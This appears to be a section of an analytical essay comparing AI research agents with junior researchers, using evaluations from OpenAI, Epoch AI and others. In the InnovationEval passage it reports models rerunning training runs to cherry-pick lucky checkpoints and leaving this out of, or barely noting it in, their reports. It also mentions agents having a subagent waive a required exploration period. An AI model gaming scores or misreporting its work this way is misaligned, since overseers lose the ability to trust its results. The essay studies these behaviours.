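Researchers could separate the two explanations by stopping a long project at each major decision and asking a fresh copy of the model and a human researcher to make the same choice. Both would get a clean summary of the research question, the instructions, the experiments so far and the remaining budget. They would choose only the next step and do no engineering. Experts would then grade their choices and the original agent's without knowing who had made each one.

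In the table-prediction run, one such point came after fourteen hours. The summary would list the six approaches, how much data each test used, the results, and the 110 hours left. The fresh copy might repeat a test with more data, look for a seventh approach, or, like the original agent, try to show that no detector could work.

The invented figures below show how often each chooser might pick a good next step.

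| Who chooses | What they see | If coherence is the problem | If judgment is the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Its own context | 30% | 30% |
| Fresh copy of the model | Clean summary | 60% | 35% |
| Human researcher | Clean summary | 65% | 65% |

The original agent trails the human by 35 points in both cases. In the first, a clean summary removes 30 points of that difference, leaving 5 that memory can't explain. In the second, the summary removes only 5. Reliably distinguishing 30% from 60% would take about 44 independent decisions per chooser, by the rule of thumb from Kohavi and colleagues. Decisions from the same project are not independent, so the test would need many projects, but each extra choice would require few resources compared with running the project.

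The summary could easily spoil the test. A summary by the original agent might pass its mistakes on to the fresh copy, for example by saying that six signals "do not work" when the tests were too small to tell. If an expert wrote the summary instead, a remark that the tests were underpowered would give away much of the answer. The safest summary would report sample sizes and results without conclusions, and its writer should not know how the project ended.

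The choice of decision points also affects the results. In Anthropic's comparison of next steps, models did far better at moments where the researcher had taken a detour than at moments where they had made a strong move. Stopping at fixed intervals would avoid selecting moments that favour the model or the researcher.

Fixed intervals would also include moments when the best choice is to carry on. This matters because asking an agent for a decision hints that the project may need one, and part of choosing a direction is noticing that without being asked. To measure how much the hint helps, researchers could also stop the original agent at the same points and ask it to choose again with its context unchanged. If it chose much better when asked, its main weakness would be failing to stop and reconsider, which better memory or better ideas might not fix.

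## Whether agents simply resemble junior researchers

New doctoral students also carry on with failing experiments until a supervisor asks whether they should. Many write good code within months but take years to become good at deciding what to study. If agents resemble these students, they really are worse at choosing research directions than at carrying out research, but the gap is unremarkable and should close as they gain experience.

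On this view, the gap is real in the sense defined earlier. A professor directing a student will usually get better results than a student directing a professor, which is the human version of R(H, A) > R(A, H). The dispute is about what causes the gap in agents and whether it will close the way it does for students.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI made the best-known version of the comparison on September 6, 2026, when it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, chief executive Sam Altman set the goal in October 2025, with a deadline of September 2026 for the intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the intern he had wanted.

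By OpenAI's definition, a research intern is a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of them long enough to occupy an experienced researcher for several days. Because people choose the direction, meeting this definition is evidence only about execution. The definition sets no success rate, and in October OpenAI's agents still failed at or needed help with most tasks of four to eight hours. The definition also leaves out learning, although many employers take on interns mainly because they expect them to improve.

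OpenAI's data on how its researchers use agents fit this division of labour. The company sorted the agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' text. That share could understate how much agents contribute to planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and a training script takes hundreds of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the company still described humans as "central to AI development".

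eWeek prefers to describe the agents as a "parallel execution layer" around human researchers. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour at OpenAI, which eWeek reads as a measure of how much work the company hands over rather than how many researchers agents could replace. A supervisor with that much help has a different problem from one with a single intern. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. If choosing directions took 10% of a researcher's time and agents did everything else instantly, the researcher could finish projects at most ten times as fast.

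### Epoch AI's work tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. In an early trial in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks like those in his job, and they failed all of them. A larger follow-up in October, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models received roughly the background information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

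The scores show what share of the requirements for an employee's work each model met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They count that as failure because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. For example, if a task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 65% of the time would meet all ten only about 1% of the time (0.65^10), and one that met each 82% of the time would meet all ten about 14% of the time.

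Hong tested a newer set of models in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The leading models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, which fits the description of a junior researcher. Some details fit less well. Hong and colleagues found that models could produce promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. A beginner might do the same, but SnyderBench found nearly the opposite, that models produced good designs for less valuable questions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

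In November's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Supervisors often make the same complaints about students' first papers. But an employee standard can't show whether an agent is at an intern's level, because an intern would presumably fail some of these tasks too. The ban on help also made the test harder than a first week at work, when a new employee could ask a colleague what the report was for or get comments on a draft.

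### How agents compare on each skill

Agents already code as well as the skilled people METR tested, and much faster than a beginner could. They have also absorbed far more of the literature than a first-year student has read. This weakens the comparison with junior researchers, who often choose poor questions because they don't know what others have tried. An agent that knows the literature and still proposes a minor variation on a published method must have some other weakness.

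In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set the token budget, the limit on how much text each model could produce, so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A student could easily make this mistake, and a supervisor would tell them to raise the limit and run the test again. The mistake is more surprising in a system that can diagnose a missing directory on a rented GPU machine, as the agent in the table-prediction run did. But the missing directory stopped the work, while a low token budget still produces numbers that look like a result.

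**Judging when evidence suffices.** *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval test. Agents had to invent a way of training language models that would match the gains of a recent paper their models had not seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

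GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, the legitimate part of the method achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

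Students also rerun experiments to get better scores, often because nobody has explained why this is a problem. But the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its own. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In any of these cases, explaining the statistics would not have fixed the problem, because the models already knew what a supervisor would normally have taught them.

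InnovationEval also gives a reason to doubt that agents have mastered execution. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch AI had built the task, and both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper, yet neither matched its result. Fable 5.1 started implementing SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments, although the method was known to work. The cause could have been a coding failure, a failure to persist, or both.

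**Asking for help.** A good intern knows when to ask a supervisor for help. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions and waits for a person's input on consequential decisions. OpenAI is describing its own product, and the tests discussed so far do little to check the claim because most gave the agent nobody to ask. OpenAI's internal data show how often researchers intervened in a task, but an intervention could be an answer to the agent's question or a correction of a mistake the agent had not noticed. Only an answer would show that the agent knew it needed help. One of the agents in the shadow evaluations never used its paid credit for an outside review.

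SnyderBench can't distinguish a model with a doctoral student's taste in research questions from one with a typical professor's, because a student would probably also lose to Snyder's most cited papers.

### How people learn to choose problems

Researchers seem to learn this skill mostly by working alongside people who have it. For *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates, many of whom had trained under other laureates. They recalled that picking up their teachers' standards and sense of which problems mattered was more important than learning facts and techniques. The interviews are weak evidence of causation, because successful scientists may credit their teachers too generously and Zuckerman did not interview students who had equally good teachers but did not win a Nobel.

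In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), the biologist Uri Alon compares problems by how feasible they are and how much they would add to knowledge, and suggests that beginners start with a relatively easy one. He also warns against taking the first problem that comes to mind. New members of his laboratory must wait three months before committing to a problem, and they spend that time reading, discussing and planning.

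Alon's rule addresses the same weakness that Hong found in models, the habit of relying on a first attempt. It resembles the 48-hour exploration period in the shadow evaluations, but agents could get a subagent to waive that period. The rule also assumes that three months of discussion will improve a student's judgment. An agent may produce a longer list of options in that time without getting better at choosing among them.

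To learn from a supervisor, a student has to see why the supervisor's version is better. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If that holds for research plans, showing an agent an expert's plan might teach it little, even if the plan stayed in its context throughout the project.

### What an agent keeps from its experience

A student who spends a year on a failed project starts the next one knowing more. A model's weights usually don't change between projects, so an agent carries over only what its scaffold saves, such as notes, files and summaries. Epoch AI's board-game experiment, mentioned earlier, tests this kind of learning. It uses an obscure game called Earthborne Rangers. In Epoch AI's version, the player explores a wilderness and can achieve up to 21 objectives.

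Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) gives one likely reason the models did not improve, which is that they tried few types of card deck. Players build a deck before each game, and a strong deck might score twice as much as a weak one. Claude Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many types as the older Claude Opus 4.1. Epoch AI also gave the models an experienced player's advice, much as a supervisor might. This added 2 to 3.5 objectives, which still left them far below the expert's score of 20. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

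Newer models do learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten games than with two, and other leading models gained two to three. Only the better of the last two games counted, so the extra eight were for practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median human player on average. But models improved little when Epoch AI gave them 18 games instead of ten, and a supervisor would worry about a student who stopped learning after ten attempts.

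Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 finished. This is a rare comparison of beginners and agents learning the same unfamiliar task, but the task isn't research. Epoch AI also measures learning differently for the two groups. For people, it subtracts the score in the first two games from the score in the last two, while for models it uses a separate run with no practice games. The human figures may be too high if people experimented in their first games instead of trying to win.

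ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tests learning within a single long task. Five models worked for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and mathematics, and received frequent feedback. Averaged over all the tasks, a model's best score so far followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score the model would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that score, and β controls how steep the curve is. If S_max is 60, t_mid is two hours and β is 1, the score is 30 after two hours, 45 after six and about 51 after twelve. Across recent generations of models, the speed of learning has doubled about every three months.

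An agent's best score so far can never fall, so it would rise even if the agent learned nothing and just kept making new attempts. But continuous runs did better than independent restarts, which suggests that agents used their earlier attempts. This fits Papailiopoulos's results, since his restarted agents kept their files. The learning in *EdgeBench* still depends on getting feedback from the task within hours, and its longest runs lasted 72 hours. Supervisors influence a student's choice of problems over years, often through remarks about projects that have already ended.

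Agents may eventually learn from supervisors in another way. A company could train its next model on records of researchers correcting the current one, and every copy of the new model would start with those lessons. Human students cannot pass on their experience so completely. This uniformity is also a drawback, because copies of a model tend to favour the same projects, whereas students in a class have different interests and make different mistakes.

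### Two explanations and their predictions

The comparison with junior researchers and the argument from checkable rewards are both compatible with agents getting better at choosing directions, but they predict that different choices will improve, and for different reasons.

| | If agents are like juniors | If checkable rewards are the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that get quick scores | Improve with practice | Improve along with execution |
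| Choices without quick scores | Improve with experience and guidance | Lag even after execution passes expert level |
| One agent working on many projects | Gradually chooses better | Need not improve until developers train a new model |

The rapid progress on TasteVal fits both explanations, inexperience and a shortage of checkable rewards, since its tasks return a score within minutes. Choices without quick scores are more informative. Models have begun to match skilled people at METR's coding tasks, but METR's staff have yet to find a model-designed evaluation useful. On SnyderBench, most models' questions still lose to Snyder's, even though their designs now usually win. On Epoch AI's tasks, models also lag in designing informative experiments and interpreting results. A shortage of checkable rewards predicts this pattern better than inexperience does, because the models are no longer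 beginners at execution or in their knowledge of the literature.

The reward explanation doesn't easily account for models' progress on SnyderBench's designs and METR's evaluation-design task, neither of which a program can grade. So the lag is not fixed, and human feedback or learning from good papers may be reducing it. Fable 5.2's higher average on Epoch AI's tasks could be another sign that the lag is shrinking. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra had in October, and an average over five kinds of work doesn't isolate judgment.

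Present trends therefore slightly favour the reward explanation. The idea that a single agent matures as a student does has the least support, because the gains from practice at Earthborne Rangers are recent and level off quickly. Most of the improvement in agents' judgment has come from replacing older models with newer ones.

A direct test would ask doctoral students in each year of their training, experienced researchers and successive models to propose projects in the same field, with equal time and access to the literature. Hall and Myers recruited PhD candidates to grade proposals for SnyderBench, and could ask a similar group to write some. If a model's questions ranked with those of first-year students and its designs with those of professors, it would have a combination of skills that few human researchers have at any stage of their careers.
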